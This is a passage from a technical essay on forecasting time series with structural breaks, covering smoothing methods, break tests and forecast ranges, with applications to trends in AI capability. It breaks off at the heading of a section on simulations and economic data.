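Exponential smoothing of the level lags behind a growing series. If the series rises by $s$ per period, the forecast ends up below the outcome by $s/K$ every time. With $K = 0.095$ and a rise of 2 per period, the gap is 21. Choosing the discount factor from past errors reduces the gap by shortening the memory, but the forecast is still a flat line, so its error grows with every period of the horizon. The model has to include the slope for trends in AI capability, because the interesting forecasts are years ahead.

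If the noise accumulates, so that each period's growth is an average rate plus noise, the earlier results apply directly to the growth rates, and the forecaster smooths those. If the observations scatter around a line instead, the simplest method is discounted least squares. Ordinary regression minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the observations. The discounted version multiplies each squared gap by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $k$ the age of the observation, so the line fits recent data more closely.

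Holt's method, from 1957, has separate rates of discounting for the level and the slope. In the notation of Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, the estimated level $\ell_t$ and slope $b_t$ are

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1}),$$

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)b_{t-1}.$$

The first equation averages the new observation with the old line's prediction. The second averages the latest rise in the level with the old slope. The forecast $h$ periods ahead is $\ell_t + h b_t$. Forecasters usually choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the squared one-step errors on past data.

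Holt's method extends simple smoothing to series whose level and slope both drift. In a long record, the discounted line is the special case of Holt's method with $\alpha = 1-\gamma^2$ and $\beta = (1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$. Gardner (2006), in *Exponential smoothing*, considers the discovery of a complete statistical basis for exponential smoothing methods the most important theoretical advance in the field since his 1985 review.

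Both methods respond slowly to a slope change, because the slope is harder to estimate than the level. One period after growth rises from 2 to 3, the series is only 1 above the old line, which could easily be noise. The gap widens each period, but it has to widen for some time before a new slope is the better explanation. The next table shows this change in a series without noise. The slow version is the discounted line with a factor of 0.9, and the fast version is Holt's method with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

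| Periods since the slope change | Share of the change in the slow slope estimate | Ten-period forecast too low by, slow | Ten-period forecast too low by, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 11% | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 30% | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 64% | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 93% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Ten periods after the change, the fast method has almost caught up with the new trend, but the slow method's long-range forecast is as far off as it was on the day of the change. The slow method's slope estimate has improved but is still too low, and its level estimate is now too low as well.

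The fast method is much noisier, however. If the noise around the line has variance 1, the estimation variance of the ten-period forecast is 3.0 for the fast method and 0.26 for the slow one. Ten periods after a slope change of 1, the fast method is still better, with an excess MSFE of about 3.7 compared with 102 for the slow one. After a slope change of 0.1, the slow method is better, with 1.3 compared with 3.0, so no setting suits both small and large changes.

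A level shift can also distort these methods' forecasts. If the series jumps by 1 and then grows at its old rate, the slow method's slope estimate rises by up to 0.039 before falling back. At its peak, this increase adds almost 0.4 to a ten-period forecast.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985) generalised Holt's method by letting the trend fade over the forecast horizon. Their damped trend multiplies the slope by a factor $\phi$ for each further period, so the forecast is

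$$\ell_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_t.$$

At $\phi = 1$ this is Holt's method. With $\phi = 0.9$ and a slope of 2, the forecast rises by 11.7 over the next ten periods instead of 20, and by no more than 18 at any horizon. Damping has a stronger effect when the trend is fitted to logarithms. A quantity that now doubles every period would be forecast to grow at most 512-fold from the forecast date, because the remaining doublings add up to nine.

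Damping reduces the effect of an error in the estimated slope and helps if growth is about to slow. It makes the forecast worse if growth continues or accelerates. After the slope increases, Holt's method already gives forecasts that are too low, and damping lowers them further. Whether to damp a trend in AI capability therefore depends on whether one expects growth to slow, and the method provides no evidence about whether it will.

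### Intercept correction and differencing

Other methods keep the old model and correct its forecasts after they have gone wrong. Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle have developed them for economic models, which often contain many variables and are hard to re-estimate from a few observations.

Intercept correction is the simplest method. If the model's latest forecast was too low by 2, the forecaster adds 2 to its next forecasts. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) shows that adding the last error at every step ahead gives unbiased forecasts if the model's constant shifted once, before the forecast date. If the model predicts a variable from its own past values, the correction at each step also carries into later forecasts. Correcting only the first step generally leaves a bias. Correcting every step still leaves a bias if the coefficient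 on the time trend has changed, because the required correction then grows every period.

The last error contains the last period's noise as well as the shift. In the location model, adding it to the old mean makes the forecast equal to the last observation, which has an excess MSFE of 1. If the old mean was accurately known, the uncorrected forecast has an excess of $\lambda^2$ after a jump of $\lambda$. The correction therefore helps only if the jump is larger than one standard deviation of the noise. If there was no jump, it doubles the MSFE from 1 to 2. Clements and Hendry mention averaging several recent errors instead. Averaging five errors from after the jump gives an excess of 0.2, the same as a post-break window of five.

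Differencing means modelling the changes in a series rather than its level. The forecast starts from the latest observation and adds average growth, so an earlier level shift is already part of the starting point. Many economic models contain a long-run relationship, for example between wages and prices, and pull their forecasts back towards it. If that relationship has shifted, they pull each forecast towards the wrong value.

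In a British example from Clements and Hendry, models of wages, prices and unemployment were estimated on data up to mid-1979, when Margaret Thatcher came to power. The models that included the long-run relationship failed badly in the 1980s, while a model in differences forecast reasonably well. In Clements and Hendry's derivations, a model in differences is unbiased if the level shifted before the forecast date and average growth stayed the same. If the level shifts after that date, both kinds of model miss it equally.

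Differencing once doesn't correct for a slope change, because the model still adds the old average growth in every period. Differencing twice removes this bias by assuming that the latest step will repeat in every future period, but it greatly increases the variance. In the earlier growth example, repeating the last step gives a ten-period MSFE of 110, which is worse than the 75 from ignoring the break.

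*Robust approaches to forecasting* (2015) derives the biases and error variances of a wider class of these methods, including when the latest observation is mismeasured or contains a one-off shock. Either problem is especially harmful here because the forecast starts from that observation. Averaging several recent steps reduces the harm, but the forecast then adapts more slowly, as it does with a longer window.

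### Smoothing when the change was a jump

A forecaster may discount old data as if the mean were drifting when it has jumped once. With $K = 0.095$, the weight on data from before the jump is $0.905^v$ after $v$ new observations, and the estimation variance is 0.050. Five periods after a jump of 1, the squared bias is 0.37 and the excess MSFE is 0.42, compared with 0.20 for a window that starts at the known break date. If the jump is 0.25, the excess from smoothing is only 0.07, while the window's is still 0.20.

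| Observations since the jump | Smoothing, jump of 0.25 | Smoothing, jump of 1 | Post-break window, any jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 0.418 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.185 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Five observations after the break, the post-break window is better than smoothing if the jump is larger than about 0.64. By 20 observations, it is at least as good for jumps of nearly any size, because its variance keeps falling, unlike that of smoothing. The comparison favours the window because it assumes the break date is known, whereas in practice the forecaster has to estimate the date from the same few observations.

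Smoothing is also justified when all the changes are jumps, provided they recur at unpredictable times. Suppose that in each period the mean has a 1% chance of jumping by 1, up or down with equal probability. Its steps then average zero, are unrelated to each other and have a variance of 0.01. The MSFE of any forecast with fixed weights depends only on these properties, so smoothing with $K = 0.095$ is the best such forecast, and its average excess is 0.105, exactly as under drift. The excess is small during long stretches without a jump and large just after one. To do better, a forecaster has to change the weights when the data suggest that a jump has occurred.

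## Detecting a break, and telling a jump from drift

A test for a break compares how well the data fit with constant parameters and with parameters that change. The simplest version, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires the analyst to know when the change would have happened. Ten observations are enough to show how it works:

10, 12, 9, 10, 9, 12, 13, 10, 12, 13.

Suppose something happened after the fifth observation that could have changed the mean. The mean of all ten is 11, and the squared gaps from it add up to 22. The first five have a mean of 10 and the last five a mean of 12, and the squared gaps from these two means add up to 12. Allowing for a change always reduces the sum, because two means fit noise better than one. The F-statistic therefore compares the reduction with the noise that remains:

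$$F = \frac{(22-12)/1}{12/(10-2)} = \frac{10}{1.5} = 6.67.$$

The 1 is the number of extra parameters, and the 8 is the number of observations minus the two estimated means. If the mean were constant and the noise independent and normal, F would exceed 5.32 5% of the time, so the change is significant at that level. In a long record the critical value is 3.84, the square of 1.96, because F in the location model is the square of the ratio of the estimated jump to its standard error.

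### Searching for the date

An analyst with no date in mind can compute F at every date and take the largest value, as Richard Quandt proposed around 1960. For the ten observations this gives:

| Observations before the split | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

The largest F is again 6.7, but it is now weaker evidence because the search picks the date that makes the change look biggest. Donald Andrews derived the large-sample distribution of the largest F, known as the sup-F statistic, in 1993. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives more accurate critical values. With one parameter, the 5% critical value is 8.28 for a search that leaves out the first and last 20% of dates, as the table does. The 6.7 is therefore no longer significant at the 5% level,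 although a large-sample value is only a rough guide for ten observations.

If the search leaves out 15% of the sample at each end, a common choice, the critical value is 8.68. At a date chosen in advance, F would exceed 8.68 by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the search raises the risk of a false alarm about as much as 16 independent tests would. Leaving out only 5% at each end raises the critical value to 9.71.

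The search has to leave out both ends of the sample because a mean or line fitted to very few observations is unreliable, so the usual test on 100 observations cannot place a break in the last 15. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010) concludes that standard tests cannot detect a break in time for a forecaster to react.

These critical values also require that information about a parameter build up evenly over the record, which is true of a mean but not of the slope of a line fitted against time. For a trend line, an analyst can instead simulate many straight lines with similar noise and base the critical value on the largest F from each simulation.

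In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. With 100 observations there are 75,287,520 ways to place five breaks, but only 5,050 possible segments. A program can fit each segment once, find the best single break for every possible end point, and use those results to find the best divisions with two or more breaks. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst tests each segment for a further break and stops when none is significant.

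This sequence can stop too early if two jumps offset each other. Suppose the mean is 0 for 40 observations, 1 for the next 20 and 0 again for the last 40. The squared deviations of this mean from its average add up to 16. The best single split removes only 2.7 of that, while splitting at both jumps removes all of it. A direct test of two breaks against none is more likely to find both jumps.

### Monitoring as new data arrive

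A forecaster usually wants to know whether a break has just happened and tests again with each new observation. If the tests were independent, twenty of them at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Sequential monitoring methods, which Chu, Stinchcombe and White introduced in 1996, keep the risk of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period at the chosen level.

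Many detection methods use a cumulative sum of forecast errors, an idea that Brown, Durbin and Evans developed in 1975. While the mean is constant, the errors largely cancel and the sum wanders around zero. After a jump, the errors on average equal the size of the jump, so the sum moves steadily away from zero. The forecaster declares a break when the sum crosses a boundary.

The need to avoid false alarms makes detection slow. Suppose the old mean is known, the noise has variance 1 and monitoring lasts 100 periods. Placing fixed boundaries at 22.4 and -22.4 on the running sum of deviations from the old mean limits the risk of a false alarm over the 100 periods to about 5%. After a jump of 1, the sum needs about 22 periods to reach a boundary, and after a jump of 0.5, about 45. After a jump of 0.2 it would need 112, which is longer than the monitoring lasts. Boundaries of other shapes detect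 early jumps sooner but later ones more slowly.

By the time the alarm comes, exponential smoothing has already adapted to most of a large jump, so a forecaster has less to gain from the alarm. Eklund and colleagues propose treating the date of the alarm as the date of the break, because the delay between them is hard to estimate. The forecaster then waits for enough new observations to fit a post-break model and shifts weight to it in equal steps. The post-break model therefore leaves out useful observations from between the break and the alarm.

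Research on global warming shows how much repeated testing can matter. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, tested five temperature datasets for a rising rate of warming. Each was tested 432 times, with the end of the record moving forward one month at a time from 1990 to 2025. When each test was judged on its own, three of the datasets first showed a significant result between March 2016 and December 2017. With critical values that allow for all 432 tests, the same three first became significant between July 2023 and July 2024, and the other two never did. Even the corrected dates show when the change became detectable rather than when it began. Foster and Rahmstorf, who fitted a trend with a discrete change, had put its start in 2013 or 2014.

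### Whether a significant break is worth modelling

A forecaster wants to know whether the true jump exceeds the threshold of one standard error derived earlier. The usual test doesn't answer this, because its null hypothesis is that there was no jump. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, instead test the null hypothesis that the full-sample and post-break forecasts are equally accurate.

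When the break date is known, this means a true jump of one standard error. The estimated jump, measured in standard errors, is therefore centred on 1 instead of 0. It exceeds 1 + 1.645 = 2.645 only 5% of the time, and squaring 2.645 gives a critical value of 7.00, compared with 3.84 for Chow's test. The 6.67 from the ten observations is therefore significant in Chow's test but falls just short in Boot and Pick's, even in a long record.

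An unknown date makes the post-break forecast worse, so the break has to be larger before modelling it helps. Boot and Pick found the required size by simulation:

| Position of the break in the record | Jump at which the forecasts are equally accurate, in standard errors | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| After 15% | 2.99 | 23.71 |
| After 50% | 1.95 | 16.74 |
| After 80% | 1.31 | 12.48 |
| After 85% | 1.18 | 11.37 |

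The sup-F test, by contrast, uses 8.68 wherever the break is. Boot and Pick attribute the pattern to the limits of the search. When the break is close to the start of the permitted range, the estimated date tends to be too late, which wastes good observations. When the break is close to the end, the estimate tends to be too early, so the window includes a few old observations, which can even help by reducing the variance.

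In the earlier example with 80 old and 20 new observations, the estimated jump has a standard error of 0.25. It has to reach 0.74 to be significant in the sup-F test and 0.88 in Boot and Pick's test.

In regressions, the result of Boot and Pick's test, like the optimal weights, depends on the values of the variables in the forecast period.

The test guards against discarding old data too readily, but much less against keeping them too long. Suppose the break date is known and the true jump is 0.5, or two standard errors. The full-sample average then has an excess MSFE of 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the post-break average. Boot and Pick's test rejects only about 26% of the time, so a forecaster who follows it would usually choose the full-sample average, which is the worse forecast. The 5% level makes sense if there are other reasons to prefer the full sample, but not if the only aim is to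 minimise the MSFE.

A forecaster can mix the full-sample and post-break forecasts, as described earlier, instead of choosing between them. If the test statistic W stands in for the unknown size of the jump, the full-sample forecast gets a weight of 1/(1 + W). For the ten observations, W is 6.67 and the weight is 0.13, so the combined forecast is 11.87. Boot and Pick find that when the break date is unknown, this combination is often more accurate than the post-break forecast, but less accurate than the full-sample forecast when the break is small.

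### Why a significant test does not establish a jump

Tests designed to find a jump also reject constancy when the parameter drifts. Suppose the mean of 100 observations follows a random walk with *q* = 0.01, as in the earlier example of drift. Splitting the record in the middle removes half of the variation in the mean on average, because the mean's level usually differs between the two halves. F at that date exceeds 8.68 in roughly a third of such records, and the largest F over all dates exceeds it more often.

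Elliott and Müller (2006), in *Efficient tests for general persistent time variation in regression coefficients*, show that this overlap is general. It applies to lasting changes that may be many or relatively few, clustered or regular, sudden or smooth. In large samples, the best test for one of these patterns is as powerful against any other pattern as the best test for that other pattern, provided the changes are equally large on average. Analysts therefore lose little by not knowing the pattern in advance, but they also learn little about which pattern is present from rejecting constant coefficients.

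The proof does not cover processes that have exactly one break no matter how long the record becomes. The working-paper version, *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models* (Elliott and Müller, 2004), therefore examines that case separately. The general test had nearly the same power to detect a single break as tests designed for one. When changes were frequent, the other tests needed 15–30% more observations to match its power.

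Their test needs no search over dates. In the location model, one subtracts the mean from the *T* observations and divides by the standard deviation of the noise to get a series $u_t$. With $r = 1 - 10/T$, one then computes

$$w_1 = u_1, \qquad w_t = r\,w_{t-1} + u_t - u_{t-1}.$$

Each $w_t$ is the error from forecasting $u_t$ by exponential smoothing with discount factor $r$. Regressing $w_t$ on $r^t$ removes the effect of the unknown starting level. The test statistic is $r$ times the sum of squared residuals from this regression, minus the sum of $u_t^2$. The test rejects a constant mean at the 5% level if the statistic is below −8.36, which means that smoothing fits much better. With 100 observations, $r$ is 0.9, close to the best discount factor for drift with *q* = 0.01.

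The test is unsuitable for very short records. With ten observations, $r$ is zero, and if the noise variance is estimated by the average squared residual, the statistic is −10 for any data, so the test always rejects. Elliott and Müller's conditions also exclude regressions on a time trend. If the noise in a growing series accumulates, one can apply the test to the changes between successive observations.

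Smooth curvature causes the same confusion in trends. Vera-Valdés considers a sup-F test that compares one straight line with two separate lines. If splitting the record removes a share *ρ* of the sum of squared residuals, then

$$F = \frac{T-4}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

When the true trend is straight, *ρ* shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*, and F stays bounded however long the record is. When the trend is steeper than linear, for example $t^2$ or $t\log t$, *ρ* stays above some positive number and F grows without limit, so with enough data the test will almost certainly detect a break even though the trend never changed suddenly.

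For example, suppose the slope starts at zero and rises by 0.005 every period, while noise with variance 1 surrounds the trend. Splitting the record in the middle gives approximately these values:

| Observations | Slope at the end | F |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 13 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 50 |

With two extra parameters, the usual critical value is about 6, though this is only approximate for a trend line. The series shows no sign of a break with the first 40 observations but overwhelming evidence of one with 80, even though its slope has risen at the same pace throughout.

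It is equally easy to mistake a single jump in slope for steady acceleration. If the slope jumps once in the middle of the record, a quadratic curve accounts for 15/16 of the squared deviation from a straight line. Two straight lines account for the same share when the true trend is quadratic. Only a sixteenth of the evidence against a constant slope therefore helps to separate a jump from steady acceleration, so a record can show clearly that growth has changed but provide very little evidence of how it changed.

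Vera-Valdés therefore tests for curvature directly, without claiming to know its exact shape. After adjusting for El Niño and solar variation, both a quadratic and a $t\log t$ trend show a significantly rising rate of warming over 1970–2025 in all five datasets. Because high or low temperatures tend to persist, the $t\log t$ estimate must be 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96. With their linear trends removed, the two curves have a correlation of 0.97. They fit the past almost equally well, but by 2050 they differ by about 0.2 °C. These results are good evidence against a constant rate of warming, but a single jump in the rate could also have produced them.

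### What can separate jump, drift and curvature

Residuals, later data and information from outside the series can provide further evidence. The table shows what to expect after fitting two separate straight lines to a growing series.

| Evidence | Jump in the slope | Drifting slope | Steady curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals around each line | No pattern | Irregular runs above and below | Above the line at both ends, below in the middle |
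| Estimated date as data arrive | Settles if the jump is large | Moves irregularly | Stays near the middle of the record |
| Growth after the estimated date | Steady at the new rate | Wanders | Keeps rising |
| Known cause at the date | Likely | Not needed | Not needed |

Residual patterns are often too faint to use. In the example with a steadily rising slope and 80 observations, the trend is 0.67 above each fitted line at the line's ends and 0.33 below it in the middle. Because the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a plot would barely show this pattern, even though F is about 50.

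The estimated break date is more informative if the record grows substantially. In the same example, it is around observation 30 when there are 60 observations and around 40 when there are 80. The estimated date of a large jump would stay where it was, but noise can move the estimated date of a small jump a long way, so a moving date doesn't rule out a jump. Data revisions can also change the conclusion. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* reports that conclusions about a slowdown since 1990 varied considerably from year to year, as statisticians revised the data and new observations arrived.

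Forecasts of later data can separate the explanations much more clearly than the past data can. Suppose that after 80 observations an analyst extends the second of the two lines by 20 periods. If the slope keeps rising, the trend will by then be 3.7 above the forecast on average. The noise and the estimation error together have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the gap is about three standard deviations. The comparison is fair only if the analyst fixes both forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The analyst also has to wait for the later data, and a new break in the meantime could make either forecast fail.

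A known cause, such as a new law or a change in how a statistical office measures something, can date a break without a search. The critical value in a long record is then 3.84 instead of 8.68. The lower value applies only if the analyst picks the cause before looking at the series. Most periods contain some event that could explain a break, so finding one near the estimated date is weak support. A real cause may also act gradually. Elliott and Müller give the example of an oil price shock, which can take several periods to have its full effect on the economy.

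## Forecast ranges when more breaks may come

A forecast range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time has to allow for future breaks. The range from a post-break window covers only the noise and the error in the estimated parameters, because it assumes that no parameter will change again before the forecast date.

When the mean in the location model is estimated from 20 post-break observations, the 95% range is the forecast plus or minus 2.0 at every horizon. If the mean has a 1% chance per period of jumping by 1, as in the earlier example, the range contains the outcome about 94% of the time ten periods ahead, but only about 84% 100 periods ahead.

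Rolling windows and discounted lines usually have the same kind of range. Exponential smoothing does better in principle, because its range can allow for future drift through *q*, but *q* is estimated from past data. If each period has a 1% chance of a jump, 61% of records of 50 observations contain no jump. The estimate of *q* from such a record is usually close to zero, so the range is again too narrow.

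### How slope changes widen the range

The problem is worse for trends. If the slope changes by *δ* at a time *u* years from now, the series at horizon *h* is off the old line by *δ*(*h* − *u*), so early changes matter most. Suppose slope changes arrive independently at a rate of *p* a year, average zero and have standard deviation *s*. Adding up the variance from every possible date gives

$$\int_0^h p\,s^2 (h-u)^2\,du = \frac{p\,s^2 h^3}{3}.$$

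Illustrative values for a capability index are *p* = 0.25, or one change every four years on average, and *s* = 7 index points a year. This value of *s* is about the size of the change that Epoch AI estimates for the ECI in 2024.

| Years ahead | Standard deviation from future slope changes, in points | Chance of no change by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 61% |
| 3 | 10.5 | 47% |
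| 5 | 22.6 | 29% |

An error in today's slope grows more slowly. If the estimated slope has a standard error of 1 point a year, this error contributes only 3 points at three years. Possible future changes then account for more than 90% of the combined variance. At the rough rate of 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, 10.5 points is about two doublings, or a factor of four.

In 47% of cases the slope doesn't change within three years and the old line remains correct. In the other 53%, the typical error is about 14 points. The errors therefore don't follow a bell curve, and a range of two standard deviations is too wide if the slope stays the same and can be much too narrow if it changes.

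The variance depends only on the product *ps*². One change every four years with a standard deviation of 7 adds as much variance as one change a year with a standard deviation of 3.5. A slope that drifts continuously with the same yearly variance also adds the same amount. A forecaster who cannot tell jumps from drift can therefore still get the variance right, but not the shape of the distribution. Level shifts matter less at long horizons because the variance they add grows in proportion to *h* rather than *h*³.

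### Treating past regimes as a sample

If a series has broken several times, the past breaks provide some evidence about future ones. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, working paper 2004, journal article 2006) uses this evidence in a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The model treats the parameters of each regime as draws from a common distribution. The more the past regimes differed, the wider that distribution is and the harder the next regime is to predict.

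The model also estimates the chance that a regime ends in any given month from how long earlier regimes lasted. A forecaster can then simulate many futures. In each simulated month the current regime either continues or ends, and if it ends, the program draws new parameters from the common distribution. The spread of the simulated outcomes gives the forecast range. If the monthly chance of a break is 1.5%, the current regime has a 40% chance of lasting another 60 months. Short-range forecasts therefore depend mostly on the current regime, but the common distribution matters more as the horizon lengthens.

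Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann applied this to the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, and the variance of the noise was about 160 times as large between October 1979 and October 1982 as between July 1960 and September 1966. They then forecast the rate for each of the 60 months after December 1997. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should miss about 10% of outcomes. It missed 35% when they assumed no new breaks and 18% when they allowed for them.

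The forecasts themselves also improved. The root mean squared error, the square root of the MSFE, was 1.37 percentage points with new breaks and 1.58 without. The error was 2.00 for a five-year rolling window and 2.04 for discounted least squares with a factor of 0.95.

The evidence on the ranges comes from a single episode. All 60 forecasts start from the same month, and interest rates fell sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the range without new breaks missed 16 of 24 outcomes, while the range with new breaks missed none. The percentages imply that in the first three years the model with new breaks missed 11 outcomes and the model without them missed five. The episode shows how badly a range can fail when it excludes further breaks, but it is weak evidence that a range allowing for them is well calibrated.

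Seven regimes are also a small sample for estimating a distribution. Most of the prior assumptions did not affect the results, but the one about how much the coefficients differ between regimes did. When Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann assumed too little difference, the estimates for the regimes clustered around their common mean. With fewer regimes, the forecaster's assumptions would matter more.

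### Leaving the number of breaks open

*Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks* (Koop and Potter, 2007) uses a model that can approximate a series with a few large breaks, a series whose parameters change every period, or anything in between. It does not require choosing the number of breaks. Each regime's length follows a Poisson distribution with its own mean, and these means are drawn from a distribution estimated from all the regimes. Breaks can also occur after the end of the sample, so the forecasts allow for them.

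In slides from November 2006, Koop and Potter criticise Chib's 1998 model, which Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann build on. In that model, a short regime is always more probable than a longer one, and the estimated breaks tend to pile up near the end of the sample.

Koop and Potter estimated their model on quarterly US GDP growth and inflation from 1947 to 2005. They found more breaks than earlier studies had, and the estimates resembled those of a model in which the parameters change every quarter. But the number of regimes depended heavily on the prior, ranging over the 236 quarters from about 12 to 78 for GDP growth and from about 87 to 191 for inflation. The 59 years of data did not show whether changes were few and large or many and small, which fits Elliott and Müller's result that tests for one pattern of change also respond to the others.

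The two models also differ in how growth behaves after a break. In Koop and Potter's model, the new parameters equal the old ones plus a random change, so the best guess of the next growth rate is the present one. The *h*³ formula rests on the same assumption. In the other model, new regimes come from a common distribution, so growth after a break tends to return towards the average of past regimes. For a trend that has recently sped up, this lowers the central forecast as well as widening the range. A record with only two regimes gives little evidence about which assumption is better.

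### Where a rate of breaks could come from

The natural estimate of *p* is the number of past changes divided by the length of the record. One change in four years gives 0.25, but with so little data the estimate is nearly useless. If changes arrive independently, the 95% interval for *p* runs from 0.006 to 1.4 a year. In the example above, the standard deviation at three years could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 25 points, even if *s* were known to be 7. A four-year record with no changes would still be compatible with a rate of up to 0.75 a year.

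A forecaster could instead look at how often other technologies have departed from their trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each departure by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. If a new invention raises it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which counts as a discontinuity of 95 years.

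AI Impacts examined 38 trends, such as bridge spans, flight speeds and the energy released per unit weight of explosive. It recorded every jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

| | All | At least 100 years | Clear departure from the trend | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
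| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 discontinuities in the last column. They include the first nuclear weapons, which equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which equaled about 2,000 years. On average, a trend had one such discontinuity per thousand years.

The yearly rate of one in a thousand from AI Impacts' data is not a safe upper bound for AI. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. That selection raises the counts, but the uneventful centuries in each data series lower the yearly rate. Of the new data points, 1.4% were large, clear discontinuities, which would imply a yearly rate far above one in a thousand in a field that sets several records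 a year.

The number of discontinuities also depends on the curve used to extrapolate. Linear or exponential extrapolation gives up to 11 discontinuities in the size of the British navy's largest warships, depending on the measure. A hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards a fixed date, fits the same data with none. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, says that much of the data seems somewhat unreliable and the method involves many judgements, but she expects the broad outlines to be right.

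The study's main limitation for trend forecasts is that it counts jumps in level, whereas *p* in the *h*³ formula is the rate of slope changes. AI Impacts does mention several slope changes. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Record flight speeds rose by 16 mph a year before 1956 and by 129 mph a year afterwards. But AI Impacts was searching for sudden advances, so it would have overlooked most slowdowns. These cases show that large slope changes happen, but they don't give a rate or a reason to assume that the changes average zero.

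A ten-year threshold is also coarse for a fast-moving field. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of that size in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012. The count would leave out a jump worth two years of progress, even though such a jump would greatly affect a three-year forecast.

Some breaks do not arrive at random, and a related trend is a better guide to them than the average rate of past breaks. Grace argues that people could have foreseen the 1957 jump in how fast weapons could cross the Atlantic, because rockets were improving faster than planes and a rocket has to fly far faster than a plane to reach another continent.

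### Adjusting the range after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of future breaks. Ordinary conformal inference builds a range from past forecast errors. If 90% of them were smaller than 3, the 90% range is the forecast plus or minus 3. This works if the data are exchangeable, meaning every order of the observations is equally likely, but a break violates that condition.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the range after every outcome. Let *α* be the desired share of misses, and *α*<sub>t</sub> the share used to set the range at time *t*. The update is

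$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where err<sub>t</sub> is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 0.1 and a step size *γ* of 0.005, the value in their experiments, a miss lowers *α*<sub>t</sub> by 0.0045 and widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one forecast in ten misses.

If *α*<sub>t</sub> falls below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide and the next forecast cannot miss. This keeps *α*<sub>t</sub> within narrow limits, and it follows that after *T* forecasts

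$$\left|\text{share of misses} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The bound holds for any data, including data with breaks. With the values above and a starting value of 0.1, it equals 181/*T*. After 10,000 forecasts, the share of misses is within 1.8 percentage points of 10%. After 60 forecasts, the bound is greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the share of misses.

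The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular forecast. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. Suppose a jump makes every error larger than any past error, and the forecaster updates neither the forecasting model nor the set of past errors. Starting from *α*<sub>t</sub> = 0.1, the method misses 23 times in a row before the range becomes wide enough. A calm period before the jump makes this worse, because 100 hits in a row raise *α*<sub>t</sub> to 0.15 and narrow the range. A step size of 0.05 reduces the 23 misses to three, but the next seven ranges are infinitely wide.

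Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, refitting the forecasting model as new data arrived. The adaptive ranges performed well for all 12, while ranges with a fixed *α* clearly failed for four, including Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The reported coverage is an average over 500 trading days, so a run of misses just after a shift might not show up in it. Coverage swung much further from 90% when they stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility.

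*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods. It drops the requirements of earlier bounds of this kind, including that the forecaster know the size of the shift and never refit the model. The new bounds still apply to averages over a stretch of forecasts, and they can be read as bounds on coverage only if the errors have a fairly smooth distribution.

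The original method also requires the forecaster to know each outcome before making the next forecast, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. A forecaster who each month predicts an AI index three years ahead will have issued 36 forecasts before learning whether the first one missed.

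## How the methods have done in simulations and on economic data

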